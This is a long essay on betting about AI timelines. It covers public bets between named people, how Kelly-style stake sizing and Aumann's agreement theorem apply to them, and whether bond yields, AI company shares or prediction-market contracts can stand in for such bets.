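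A reader pointed out that Grilo's bet could still go to the wrong person. If superintelligence existed in 2027 but did nothing dramatic, and was not widely recognised until 2030, Metaculus would resolve the question a year after the other side had to pay Grilo. Someone who gives superintelligence a 60% chance by the end of 2028 would expect to gain $2,000 if recognition were immediate. If they think there is only a two-in-three chance that Metaculus would have recognised it by then, their chance of winning falls to 40%, and they should expect to lose $2,000.

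Metaculus might also close before 2029, or remove or reword the question. Under the original terms, Grilo wins if the question never resolves, so only the other side depends on the website's survival. In reply, he offered a later deadline and agreed to cancel the bet if the criteria changed, unless both sides wanted to continue. A later deadline helps if recognition is slow, but it also leaves more time in which the website could close. At a 5% chance of closing each year, the total chance would be about 19% over four years and 40% over ten. The agreement to cancel would need to cover the website closing or the question being removed, as well as rewording.

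Another reader objected that the question asks how much time will pass between "weak AGI" and superintelligence. The definition of weak AGI is disputed, so Metaculus might have to resolve the question as ambiguous even after superintelligence arrived. Grilo replied that neither side would then pay, which would reduce the bet's expected value for both.

That is wrong if the ambiguity arises mainly when superintelligence has arrived, because Grilo would otherwise lose the bet in those cases. Suppose Metaculus would call the question ambiguous in one out of five such cases. The person who gives superintelligence a 60% chance would then win 48% of the time and still lose 40% of the time, so their expected gain would fall from $2,000 to $800. The expected gain of a sceptic who gives it 2% would rise slightly, from $9,600 to $9,640.

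When Grilo discussed the offer with readers, nobody had accepted it, and approaches to prominent people who worry about AI had also failed. He thought the most likely explanation was that people don't really believe in short timelines. But slow recognition alone could lead a sincere believer to decline, even if money would still be useful after superintelligence, so the refusals were weak evidence of what anyone believed.

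A named judge can avoid some of these problems when the target is narrow enough. Alexander had bet that AI would learn to draw pictures that matched detailed descriptions, and Edwin, whose team at the company Surge produced the test pictures, judged the results. Alexander writes in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that Edwin accepted two of the five scenes in January 2024, one short of what Alexander needed. Among the rejected scenes, the llama had no bell on its tail and the raven had no key in its mouth. Traders had given a 62% chance that Edwin would rule for Alexander, so people can misjudge even a narrow ruling. But both sides could check the pictures themselves, which they can't do with AGI.

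### Caplan's exams

Caplan has also bet against AI progress. Barnett, who this time took the side of faster progress, bet him that an AI would be able to pass Caplan's exams by 2029. Caplan has said he seems likely to lose, and traders in a related market on Manifold gave him a 7% chance of winning.

An exam is a convenient proxy because the questions already exist and a professor can mark the answers in an afternoon, so neither side has to wait for official statistics or a vote. Exams work for people because someone who can explain economics well can usually do many related things, but the same may not be true of a machine. People once took skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence, yet computers beat the world champion without acquiring any of the other abilities people associate with strong players.

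Failing would therefore be stronger evidence about short timelines than passing. Suppose someone with short timelines gives AI a 99% chance of passing by 2029, and a sceptic who doubts that exams measure AGI gives it 80%. If AI passes, the odds on short timelines rise by a factor of 0.99 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2, so an observer who gave short timelines a 10% chance should move only to 12%. If AI fails, the odds fall by a factor of 20, and the observer should move to about 0.6%. On these figures, a sceptic who bet on failure would be betting on a result they thought only 20% likely, and the more likely result would do little to settle the dispute.

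A good proxy is an outcome to which the two sides assign very different probabilities, like the cruxes that the forecasters searched for in 2023. Benchmarks often fail that test. A sceptic like Erdil, who expects high scores, has no reason to bet against them and should look for a measure of ordinary work. Someone who expects AI to struggle with exams, as Caplan did, can sensibly bet on exams and learn something from losing.

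The exam bet did not change Caplan's broader opinion. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he still expects AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which took decades to have their full effect, while Karnofsky suspects that it will change the world economy dramatically, for better or worse. Caplan calls that summary of their disagreement "vague poetry", and the two took about a month to turn it into terms they could both sign.

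## How much to stake, and against whom

Some sceptics do make large bets. On 14 August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll posted on X proposing a bet that AI would not soon bring explosive growth to the United States. By 16 August he and Andrew Ho had agreed to stake $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen.

### The growth bet of August 2026

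MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US output per person, after inflation, is at least 15% above its earlier peak. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* defines that peak as the highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. If a deep recession cut output per person from 100 to 85 and it recovered to 100 a year later, growth that year would be almost 18%, but Moll and Ho would not lose, because output would only have regained its old peak.

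Another rule protects MacAskill's side by counting only human beings as people. If official statistics included AI systems in the population, output per person could fall during the boom his side expects.

The bet settles as soon as the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which measures US output, publishes a qualifying quarter, or in early 2034 if there has been none. If a figure falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors use the bureau's third estimate for that quarter. A neutral arbiter, not yet chosen, will rule on disputes. All payments rise with consumer prices from August 2026. Nobody has put money in escrow, so each side relies on the other's reputation to get paid.

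The total combines three separate bets. Moll stakes $40,000 against MacAskill's $10,000. Ho has one bet with Albanie and one with Cohen, and stakes $100,000 against $25,000 in each. He will win both or lose both, so he should treat them as a single $200,000 bet when deciding how much to risk. If MacAskill wins, Moll will pay a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks. Their bet may have grown since August. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), a second-hand account, gives Moll's stake as $80,000 against $20,000, and adds Dwarkesh Patel to MacAskill's side and Robin Hanson to Moll's.

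The 15% threshold means Moll could be wrong about growth and still win the bet. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and treat 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. If output per person grew by 14% a year for seven years, it would reach 2.5 times its starting level. Their argument would have failed badly, but Moll would still collect his $10,000.

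Bryan Caplan had already made two smaller bets on growth. Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* gives the terms of one with Matthew Barnett, modelled on Barnett's earlier bet with Ted Sanders. The other is the bet with Holden Karnofsky that took a month to negotiate.

| Sceptic and opponent | Sceptic's stake | Opponent's stake | Implied probability | What the opponent needs | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
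| Sanders and Barnett, 2023 | $4,000 in shares | $1,000 in shares | 20% | World output or energy use more than 30% above its earlier yearly peak | Start of 2043 |
| Caplan and Barnett, 2023 | $2,000 in shares | $500 in shares | 20% | World output more than 30% above its earlier yearly peak | Start of 2043 |
| Caplan and Karnofsky | $5,000 | $1,000 | 16.7% | World output at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it | End of 2044 |
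| Moll and Ho against three others, 2026 | $240,000 | $60,000 | 20% | US output per person at least 15% above its earlier peak | End of 2033 |

The odds are nearly the same in all four bets, but Moll and Ho are staking 120 times as much as Caplan staked against Barnett. They also allow seven years while Caplan allows almost 20, though the growth they are betting against is smaller and only has to happen in one country.

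Karnofsky can win without a year of explosive growth, since growth of about 7.2% a year for 20 years would quadruple world output. He can also win through a catastrophe. Caplan will judge the result, and has promised to count production that official statistics might miss, such as things that AI systems build in space and no human buys. That gives Karnofsky more protection against odd statistics than Moll's opponents have, but he has to trust Caplan's judgement.

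Caplan and Barnett set their stakes in shares of the S&P 500, at the price on 27 July 2023, because $2,000 would be trivial by 2043 if Barnett were right. This makes the bet worse for Caplan than its odds suggest. If shares tripled in value by 2043 with explosive growth and doubled without it, Caplan would either lose $6,000 or win $1,000. To expect a profit, he would need his chance of losing to be below about 14%, instead of 20%. Moll and Ho avoid this by tying payments to consumer prices, but MacAskill's side may then win a sum that looks small in the economy it predicts.

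### The right stake at four to one

Dora, an invented economist, could join Moll's side at the same odds, staking $40,000 to win $10,000. If she gives explosive growth by 2033 a 5% chance, she gains 0.95 × $10,000 − 0.05 × $40,000 = $7,500 on average. If she cared only about the average, she should stake everything she has, because each extra $4 adds 75 cents. But she would then have a 5% chance of losing it all.

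The Kelly rule, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956, instead finds the share of wealth that makes a gambler's money grow fastest over a long run of similar bets. If Dora stakes a share *f* of her wealth at four to one, a win multiplies her wealth by 1 + *f*/4 and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. With a chance *q* of losing, the rule picks the *f* that maximises

(1 − *q*) × ln(1 + *f*/4) + *q* × ln(1 − *f*),

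and the answer is *f* = 1 − 5*q*. At any other odds, the best share is 1 minus the chance of losing divided by the break-even chance of losing, which here is 20%.

| Dora's chance of losing | Average gain on a $40,000 stake | Kelly share of wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $9,000 | 90% |
| 5% | $7,500 | 75% |
| 10% | $5,000 | 50% |
| 15% | $2,500 | 25% |
| 20% | $0 | nothing |

Each percentage point of probability changes the stake by five percentage points of wealth. A low probability is enough to justify taking the bet, but a large stake also requires a precise estimate. Suppose Dora has $400,000 and stakes $300,000 because she puts her chance of losing at 5%. If she is right, the Kelly rule values the bet as equivalent to a certain gain of about $39,000. If the chance is actually 15%, the bet is equivalent to a certain loss of about $24,000.

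Dora doesn't need to be certain of her probability, because only its average matters for a single bet, though that average is hard to estimate. If she finds 5% and 15% equally plausible, she should stake half her wealth, just as she would if she had said 10%.

Longer odds make the problem worse. Someone who risks $49 to win $1 breaks even at a 2% chance of losing. By the same formula, they should stake half their wealth if the chance is 1% and nothing if it is 2%. Nobody's evidence about AI is good enough to distinguish those two figures. A large stake is therefore hardest to justify for firm sceptics, who ought to accept the longest odds.

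Real sceptics are often less precise than Dora. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, the economist Matt Clancy gave explosive growth a 10% to 20% chance, "depending on how I'm feeling", while Tamay Besiroglu gave it 65%. They were discussing what happens once AI can do most human tasks, without a 2033 deadline. But if Clancy had the same range for Moll's bet, he would stake half his wealth on some days and nothing on others under the Kelly rule.

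Moll and Imas offer a way to estimate the probability. They argue that double-digit growth needs five things to be true together:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, and not mainly on goods that still need human labour or scarce materials.
- There are buyers for the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy a lot of economic value.
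- AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

Suppose each of the five conditions has a 55% chance, given that the ones before it hold. The chance of all five is 0.55⁵, or about 5%. If each has a 72.5% chance, the result is 20% and the bet has no value. A sceptic could easily hesitate between 55% and 72.5% on whether firms will invest enough, for example. The method gives good reasons for a low probability, but small changes in the five probabilities change the stake a lot.

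Moll and Imas call the uncertainty enormous and say they are not making a forecast, but they also point to Moll's bet as money behind their view. These positions are consistent, because Moll only needed to think the chance was clearly below 20% and could then keep the stake to an affordable loss.

Bettors can also easily estimate the probability of the wrong event. To explain his bet with Barnett, Caplan asks how world output could "more than double in a year" when it takes a decade to get the right building permits. But he loses if output grows by just over 30%, so his chance of losing should be higher than whatever chance he gives a doubling.

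The Kelly rule assumes many similar bets, and a bet on growth by 2033 comes only once. For a single bet, the rule still gives the right stake for someone who values each doubling of wealth equally, and more cautious people should stake less, perhaps half as much. This is a reason to refuse a $300,000 bet but not a $1,000 one. Someone with $160,000 who put the chance of losing as high as 15% could match Moll's whole stake without exceeding the Kelly share.

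### What a dollar is worth after a loss

So far, only the bet has changed Dora's wealth. But the economy in which she loses would be very different from today's, and a dollar might be worth more or less to her there. If she gives explosive growth a 5% chance, she wins $1 in 95 cases out of 100 and loses $4 in the other five. If a dollar is worth *m* times as much to her with explosive growth as without it, the bet breaks even when 0.95 = 0.05 × 4 × *m*, so *m* = 4.75. At 15%, *m* = 1.42.

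If the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to income, Dora's income would have to fall by 79% for a dollar to be worth 4.75 times as much to her, and by 29% for it to be worth 1.42 times as much.

Explosive growth makes the average person richer by definition, but it might not make Dora richer. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Growth then reaches 15% a year, the share of national income that goes to workers falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Owners of capital gain from the beginning, but workers as a group don't earn as much as they did at the start until output has grown by a third, which takes about two years at 15%.

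Suppose Dora lives entirely on her salary. In that scenario she has a one-in-five chance of losing her job and living on 30% of her former income, and otherwise earns the same as before. On average, a dollar would be worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (1 ÷ 0.3), or about 1.47 times as much to her as it is now. That is just enough to rule out the bet if she puts her chance of losing the bet at 15%, but far from enough at 5%. Even if she were certain to lose her job, a dollar would be worth only 3.3 times as much.

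Suppose instead that most of Dora's wealth is in shares, and that explosive growth would double it. A dollar would then be worth half as much to her if she lost the bet, so she could accept it as long as her chance of losing was no more than one in three.

The same considerations change the size of the stake. Let *W* be everything Dora would have if growth stayed ordinary, including savings and future pay, and let *L* be what she would have if growth exploded, both before settling the bet. The best stake is (1 − *q*) × *L* − 4*q* × *W*. With *W* at $400,000, the best stake is as follows.

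| Dora's wealth if growth explodes | Best stake at a 5% chance of losing | Best stake at a 15% chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $110,000 | none, and she should bet on the other side |
| $400,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| $800,000 | $680,000 | $440,000 |

In the top right-hand case, Dora should stake $17,500 to win $70,000 on explosive growth, although she thinks it unlikely. The bet would serve as insurance, as it does for the translator who bets on AGI in case it takes her job. In the bottom row, Dora should promise more than she owns today, which is possible only because the bet has no escrow. An opponent would have good reason to doubt that she could pay.

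MacAskill's side has the same problem as Cleo, who expected money to be less useful to her after AGI. If a dollar would be worth half as much to them in a booming economy, they need to give explosive growth more than a one-in-three chance for the bet to be worthwhile. MacAskill's choice of charity could raise the value of his winnings if he thinks AI safety work would be most urgent in such an economy. We can therefore infer little about his side's beliefs from the implied probability of 20%, except that they think the chance is probably higher.

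### What the opponent may know

Suppose Emil, also invented, offers Dora the bet because he gives explosive growth a 35% chance. If she thinks he is as likely to be right as she is, she might give both estimates equal weight. Her estimate would then rise from 5% to 20%, and she would have no reason to bet. If she gives Emil's estimate a quarter of the weight, hers rises to 12.5% and the Kelly share is 37.5%. Dora can therefore have reason to bet less, or not at all, because Emil may understand the question as well as she does, even if she still thinks explosive growth is unlikely.

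In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a stronger version of this point. Suppose two people start with the same probabilities and reason correctly from whatever evidence each has seen. Suppose also that their current probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Then their probabilities must be equal, even if neither has shown the other any evidence.

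This works because a stated probability carries information about the evidence behind it. Suppose Dora and Emil both began at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and then saw independent evidence. Dora's evidence cut the odds by a factor of 4.75, to 1 to 19 (5%). Emil's raised them by a factor of about 2.15, to 35 to 65 (35%). Once they tell each other their probabilities, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was and combine the two. The odds become 0.25 × 2.15 ÷ 4.75, or about 1 to 9, so both should now say 10%. Dora would still like the bet on those terms, but Emil would withdraw.

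Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey extended this idea to trade in 1982. Their no-trade theorem applies to people who start with the same beliefs and have already made every trade that benefits them for other reasons, such as insurance. If each then receives private information, that information alone can't lead them to trade with each other.

A card game shows why an opponent's willingness to bet is discouraging. Two players each draw a card from their own set, numbered 1 to 10, and look at it in private. If both agree, they bet $100 on who has the higher card. A player with a 1 can't win and will refuse. A player with a 2 could beat only a 1, and anyone holding a 1 has refused, so the player with the 2 should refuse as well. The same reasoning rules out a 3, a 4, and so on up to a 9. Only a player with a 10 can safely accept, and the best possible result is then a tie.

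Staff at AI companies plausibly know things that would help them win bets on timelines. METR's November report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research drew on internal data. *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) counted the report among the three big stories of its week. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders could read METR's estimate, but employees could see much more of the evidence behind it. A sceptic should be wary of betting against those employees on how soon AI will automate AI research.

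Insiders have a smaller advantage in a bet on US output. Inside knowledge helps with whether AI will automate research, and perhaps with how quickly it can automate other work, but it doesn't help much with building permits, consumer spending or investment by ordinary firms. Suppose Dora starts at 55% for each of Moll and Imas's five conditions, and an insider persuades her to raise research automation to 95%. Her estimate that all five hold rises from 5% to about 9%. If she also raises economy-wide automation to 95%, it reaches 15%. She would still bet, but her Kelly share falls from 75% to 25%.

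Moll and Imas are extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in its abilities is under way, so most of what an insider could tell them about capabilities, such as news of an impressive unreleased model, should hardly change their view. They suggest that insiders expect too much growth mainly because they extrapolate from what is happening around them to the rest of the economy. That may be right, but economists can make the opposite mistake by extrapolating from a century of growth at about 2%. Insiders have also forecast AI progress better than most, which is a reason to give their forecasts some weight even outside their field.

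The theorems imply that people shouldn't bet, but they rest on very demanding assumptions, so the August agreement doesn't refute them. People may enjoy betting, want publicity or value money differently, and nobody can be sure that an opponent reasons correctly. They may also start from different beliefs. According to Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the two groups stay far apart even when they are paid to find common ground, perhaps because of their starting beliefs. If so, Dora can infer from Emil's offer mostly that he started from different beliefs, and she can reasonably accept the bet.

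The August bet looks like a case of this kind. In *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, on Marginal Revolution, Alex Tabarrok saw a genuine disagreement with no bluffing on either side, and said he would side with Moll. The two sides also argued out their terms in public, so neither had much reason to suspect the other of hiding a decisive fact.

A sceptic who offers a bet to anyone will attract the people who think the offer is most mistaken, and some of them will know something the sceptic doesn't. The risk is lower if the sceptic approaches a particular person whose reasons are already public.

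### Telling a reason from an excuse

The fifth premise of the argument for betting is that the offer carries no information. A sceptic can easily deny this, but to be honest she must then revise her public forecast. If Dora publicly gives explosive growth a 5% chance and then refuses Emil's bet because he may know better, her considered probability is closer to 20%, and she should publish that figure instead. Experts also disagreed before Emil made his offer, so she can treat it as news only if it gives her evidence beyond that disagreement, for example that an employee with access to unreleased models is willing to stake a year's salary.

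A sceptic who finds the stake too large has reason to ask for a smaller one. Someone who refuses a $100,000 bet because their 5% estimate might really be 15% should accept a $1,000 one, since it is favourable at either figure. If the estimate might really be 25%, the sceptic can propose better odds. Staking $2 to win $1 breaks even at a one-in-three chance of losing, so it is still favourable at 25%. Someone who is sure that short timelines are absurd should be able to name odds at which they would bet.

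A sceptic may refuse to bet against explosive growth for fear of losing both the bet and a job. One way to test this reason is to ask whether the sceptic would bet on growth instead. Someone who gives explosive growth a 5% chance, and expects a dollar to be worth more than 4.75 times as much after it, should want to bet on it at four to one. If a dollar would be worth six times as much, each dollar staked on growth brings an average benefit of 0.05 × 4 × 6 − 0.95 = 0.25. A sceptic who cites this fear but has no interest in betting on growth probably has a different reason for refusing.

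None of the three gives someone who puts the chance at 1% much reason to refuse. Their Kelly share at four to one is 95% of wealth. For refusing to make sense, a dollar would have to be worth almost 25 times as much to them after a loss, or they would have to give Emil's view more than half the weight. They can still refuse because they doubt they would be paid, dislike the resolution criteria or find betting a nuisance, but not because the odds are unfavourable.

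## Taking the same position in financial markets

A sceptic who doubts that an opponent would pay, or who doesn't want to negotiate terms, could use a financial market instead. The US Treasury sold $25 billion of 30-year bonds on one day in November 2026, according to RTTNews' *Thirty-Year Bond Auction Attracts Below Average Demand* (2026). In a market that size, an investor can stake millions without having to find someone who disagrees with them about AI. The price of a long bond depends on long-term interest rates, and some economists think those rates should already be much higher if transformative AI is near.

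### Why short timelines should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that expecting AI to bring explosive growth or kill everybody should raise the *real interest rate*, the rate after inflation. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, while people who expect to be dead by then have no reason to save. Either way, lenders become scarce, which pushes the rate up. The rate should rise as soon as investors expect the event, which could be years before it happens.

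Economists summarise this in a formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + ηg

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the expected yearly growth of consumption per person. The term *ρ* measures how heavily people discount the future, including for the chance that they won't live to see it, and *η* measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer.

When *η* is 1, the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to income. If incomes will be 10% higher next year, a dollar will then be worth about 10% less to a lender, who needs about 10% more back to break even. If *ρ* is 1%, the lender wants another 1% for waiting, so the interest rate is 11%. With growth of 2%, the rate would be 3%, and with growth of 30%, a common threshold for explosive growth, it would be 31%. A 2% yearly risk of extinction would add about two percentage points to *ρ*, and therefore to the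 rate.

Explosive growth is uncertain, so a realistic calculation has to weight it by its probability. In the forum post that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish assumed some chance each year that transformative AI would arrive. They assumed that if it did, it would kill everybody with 15% probability and otherwise raise growth from 1.8% to 30% a year. The table shows how much this adds to the real interest rate on a 30-year loan.

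| Chance of transformative AI | Points added to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 |

The model gave a rate of 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI, while the actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. The model evidently overstates the level of rates, so only the differences between its predictions are informative. Those differences are very large for short timelines, and Chow and colleagues concluded that investors were giving transformative AI within ten years a very low probability. If the investors were wrong, anyone with short timelines could make a lot of money by betting that rates would rise.

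They think it is reasonable to assume by default that the market is right, because markets are good at uncovering information. After the American hydrogen bomb tests of 1954, for example, the shares of lithium producers rose 461%, although the government had not said that the bombs used lithium. But some people already knew about the lithium, and nobody yet knows what the growth rate will be in 2035.

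### How well the formula has held

The 2023 paper tests the link between real rates and growth with surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries. On average, the real rate rose by about 0.53 points for each percentage-point rise in expected growth. By that estimate, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% would raise the real rate by about four points, half of what the simple formula predicts. Changes in expected growth explained no more than 10% of the variation in changes in rates.

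The main sample covers only small changes in expected growth. To limit the influence of outliers, Chow and colleagues dropped cases in which expected growth moved by more than half a point between consecutive surveys, though they report that keeping these cases does not change the direction of the results. A jump of eight points would be 16 times that limit. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect in ordinary times but gives little indication of its size in a growth explosion.

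Uncertainty can also lower the interest rate, because people who fear a bad outcome save more. When *η* is 1, the rate falls by half the variance of growth. Growth would need a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points a year to cancel the full eight-point rise. That is implausible for the whole economy, but much less so for a household that could either lose its income or own part of the boom.

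Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model around differences of this kind between households. According to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in the model rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. But in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca had found that rates rise substantially. In that earlier model, AI gives the richest households the largest share of the income that workers lose, so households compete for wealth before it arrives, which pushes rates up. Whether rates rise or fall therefore depends on who gains from AI and how they prepare. Chow and colleagues expected this objection and answered that rates mostly reflect the wishes of wealthy people, who would be the ones getting richer.

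Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the kind of growth matters too. If AI mainly brought new goods that people badly wanted, such as treatments for ageing, an extra dollar might stay valuable to them however rich they became, so they would keep saving.

Even if the formula is right, prices may not move in time. Investors with short timelines may control too little money to shift a market of many trillions of dollars, and they can run out of money before others agree with them. To bet on rising rates, they would *short* long bonds, which means borrowing them, selling them and hoping to buy them back more cheaply. If bond prices rise first, the lender can demand more security and force the investor to close the position at a loss. Strange Loop Canon, a blog, makes this point about most instruments for betting on AI doom, and adds that somebody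 who expects the end to come without warning has no trade to make. Borrowing at a fixed rate avoids much of the problem, since the borrower spends the money immediately and doesn't need prices to move.

### What yields did when new models came out

In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied how bond yields, the returns that buyers lock in, changed around 15 AI release dates in 2023 and 2024. Treasury yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average, although under the Ramsey rule, signs of faster AI progress should have raised them.

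In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026), Andrews and Farboodi expanded the sample to 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025. To check for coincidence, they compared the results with those from 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After adjusting for the many bonds they tested, they found that chance would produce changes as large as those in the 15 trading days either side of a release about 4% of the time. For 30 days either side, the figure was 13%, so that evidence is not convincing.

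They then split the releases by whether the Metaculus median for AGI moved earlier. Yields fell significantly in both windows around the 17 releases where it did, and did not change significantly around the other 13. This is some evidence that investors respond to AI progress itself. *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates?*, by the asset manager PIMCO, also found that long-dated real yields tended to fall around 43 release days.

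Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, casts some doubt on the result. He added models whose weights anyone can download, for a total of 23 open models and 24 closed ones. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases and rose by about 0.1 points around open ones, so the overall change was roughly zero. He also found no meaningful difference in yield changes between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later. Open and closed models use much the same technology, so it is hard to see why their releases should shift expectations about AGI in opposite directions.

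The combined effect also seems impossibly large. Björkegren calculates that the 2023 and 2024 releases in the original study together lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points. In the simple version of the model, that could mean investors cut their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by three points. Their estimate would have had to start at 3% or more, and there was no sign of that in the low rates of 2022.

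Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations for falling yields. Good news about AI might enrich wealthy households that save a lot, or make US government debt look safer by improving the public finances. They can't tell which is right. Their study suggests that investors think AI matters for the whole economy, but it can't be used to estimate an AI timeline.

### What long bonds already pay a sceptic

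On 23 November 2026, inflation-protected Treasury bonds paid a real yield of 2.58% over five years, 2.78% over ten and 3.19% over 30, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), an article on the German finance site aktiencheck.de. The 30-year yield has roughly doubled since the end of 2022. If AI had caused the whole rise of 1.6 percentage points, the rise would correspond to a somewhat over 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 in the table above.

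AI probably isn't responsible for most of this year's rise in real yields. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) attributes it mainly to an inflation shock. In November a sale of ten-year inflation-protected bonds had the highest real yield since 2002, which *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) links to high inflation and an expected central bank rate increase. The ten-year real yield was much higher, at 4.41%, in January 2000, during a productivity boom far milder than the one people with short timelines expect. Klein (2026) uses that boom to argue in *AI, Productivity, and Rates* that real rates are now lower than a lasting rise in productivity growth would imply.

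Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, instead use technology companies' huge spending on AI to infer high expected growth with great uncertainty. Those companies are investing based on their own forecasts, while the bond market includes pension funds and foreign governments that may never have thought about AI.

A sceptic can bet against a jump in rates by owning long bonds. Suppose Ana, who gives AGI by 2030 a 2% chance, buys a 30-year inflation-protected bond instead of a five-year one. If yields stay the same, she earns an extra 0.61 percentage points a year. If AI raised all real yields by 6.5 points, the figure for a 50% chance of AGI by 2032, her bond would lose about 63% of its value and the five-year bond about 25%, so choosing the longer one would cost her 38 points. She breaks even if the chance of such a jump is 0.61 ÷ 38.61, or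 about 1.6% a year, which is roughly 6% over four years.

On those terms Ana should expect a gain, and she can sell on any working day to somebody who doesn't know her views. But the bond is a loose proxy for AGI, like the benchmarks in earlier bets. Rates could jump because investors come to expect AGI, whether or not it arrives, and they can rise for reasons unrelated to AI. Multpl's *30 Year Real Interest Rate* gives a yield of 2.61% for 15 December 2025. Somebody who bought then had lost about 8% after inflation by late November 2026, with no sign that AI was the cause. An investor who shorted long bonds at the end of 2022 because of short timelines would also have made money for reasons unrelated to AI.

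A private bet can offer better odds than the bond market. Benjamin Moll is risking $40,000 to win $10,000 from William MacAskill. To earn an extra $10,000 over the same seven years by holding 30-year bonds instead of five-year ones, Ana would need about $234,000 of the 30-year bonds, and the jump in rates would cost her about $89,000. If she trusts her opponent and wants a position on growth, she should prefer Moll's terms.

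The comparison changes if she already owns long bonds. If $400,000 of her pension is in them, she would lose about $250,000 in the jump even without a bet. A private bet would add to that risk and bring counterparty risk, which the Treasury bond hardly has. She could reasonably decline a large bet for that reason, and she could show an observer her pension statement as evidence that she has money at stake.

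### Why shorting AI shares is a different bet

A sceptic about short AI timelines can still expect AI companies to do very well, which is a problem for the common suggestion that sceptics should short those companies' shares. Andrews and Farboodi note that a firm could earn large profits by doing some work slightly more cheaply than employees do, without much effect on economic growth. Somebody who expects AI to be as important as the spreadsheet and AGI to be 40 years away therefore has no reason to short AI companies.

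The shares could also fall even if AGI is near. Chow and colleagues point out that a government might nationalise the company that builds it, that the winner might be a company whose shares the public can't buy, and that shares are worthless if everybody is dead. Higher interest rates would also reduce the present value of future profits.

That last effect can be strong. If a company's dividends grow at a rate *g* for ever, its shares are worth 1 ÷ (*r* − *g*) times its yearly dividend. If *ρ* is again 1% but *η* is 2, the Ramsey rule gives a rate of 5% when growth is 2%, and the shares are worth about 33 times the dividend. With growth of 10%, the rate is 21% and the shares are worth only about nine times the dividend. If *η* is 1, they are worth 100 times the dividend in both cases. This calculation is for the average company, and AI companies could grow much faster, but it means that investors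 can't infer an AI timeline from a high share price alone.

Investors may also hold AI shares as insurance. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a paper whose main text was written by an AI system, models investors who fear that AI will take away their income and buy AI shares to make up for it. They pay more than the expected profits justify, just as people pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim. If that is right, the shares are expensive partly because people fear AGI, rather than because they think it likely. A sceptic who shorts them is in effect selling that insurance, which could be profitable on average. But the sceptic would lose money if AGI arrived, perhaps around the time they lost their job.

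The potential loss is also much larger than in a private bet. Someone who shorts $10,000 of shares can gain at most $10,000, but loses $20,000 if the price triples. This can happen even if the sceptic is right that a crash is coming. Moll can't lose more than his agreed stake, adjusted for inflation, and a temporary boom in share prices costs him nothing.

### Contracts on AGI and the cost of waiting

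A contract on AGI itself is a direct bet on timelines, with no need to predict how AGI would affect interest rates or profits. Kalshi and Polymarket run real-money prediction markets and hold the stakes in escrow. The contract still needs a test for whether AGI has arrived. One that pays when a company announces AGI, for example, is partly a bet on how that company uses the term.

When a bet takes years to settle, even a winning one can earn less than a Treasury bond. Suppose a "no" share, which pays $1 if AGI has not arrived in four years, costs $0.88. A winning buyer earns (1 ÷ 0.88)^(1/4) − 1, or about 3.2% a year. On 19 November 2026 Treasuries paid 4.84% over two years and 5.10% over ten, according to a separate article also headed *US-Anleihen* (2026). At 4.9%, the same 88 cents would grow to about $1.07 in four years, so even someone who knew that AGI wouldn't arrive by then would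 earn more from the Treasury bond.

This leaves unlikely events overpriced. At 4.9% interest, a certain dollar in four years is worth about 83 cents now, so "yes" shares could trade at up to 17 cents without giving anyone a reason to bet against an impossible event. People with short timelines can keep the price up, and those who disagree have better uses for their money. A "no" buyer could still profit early if "yes" holders lost interest and sold, pushing the price down, but can't count on that. An exchange that paid the Treasury rate on locked-up stakes would remove the problem.

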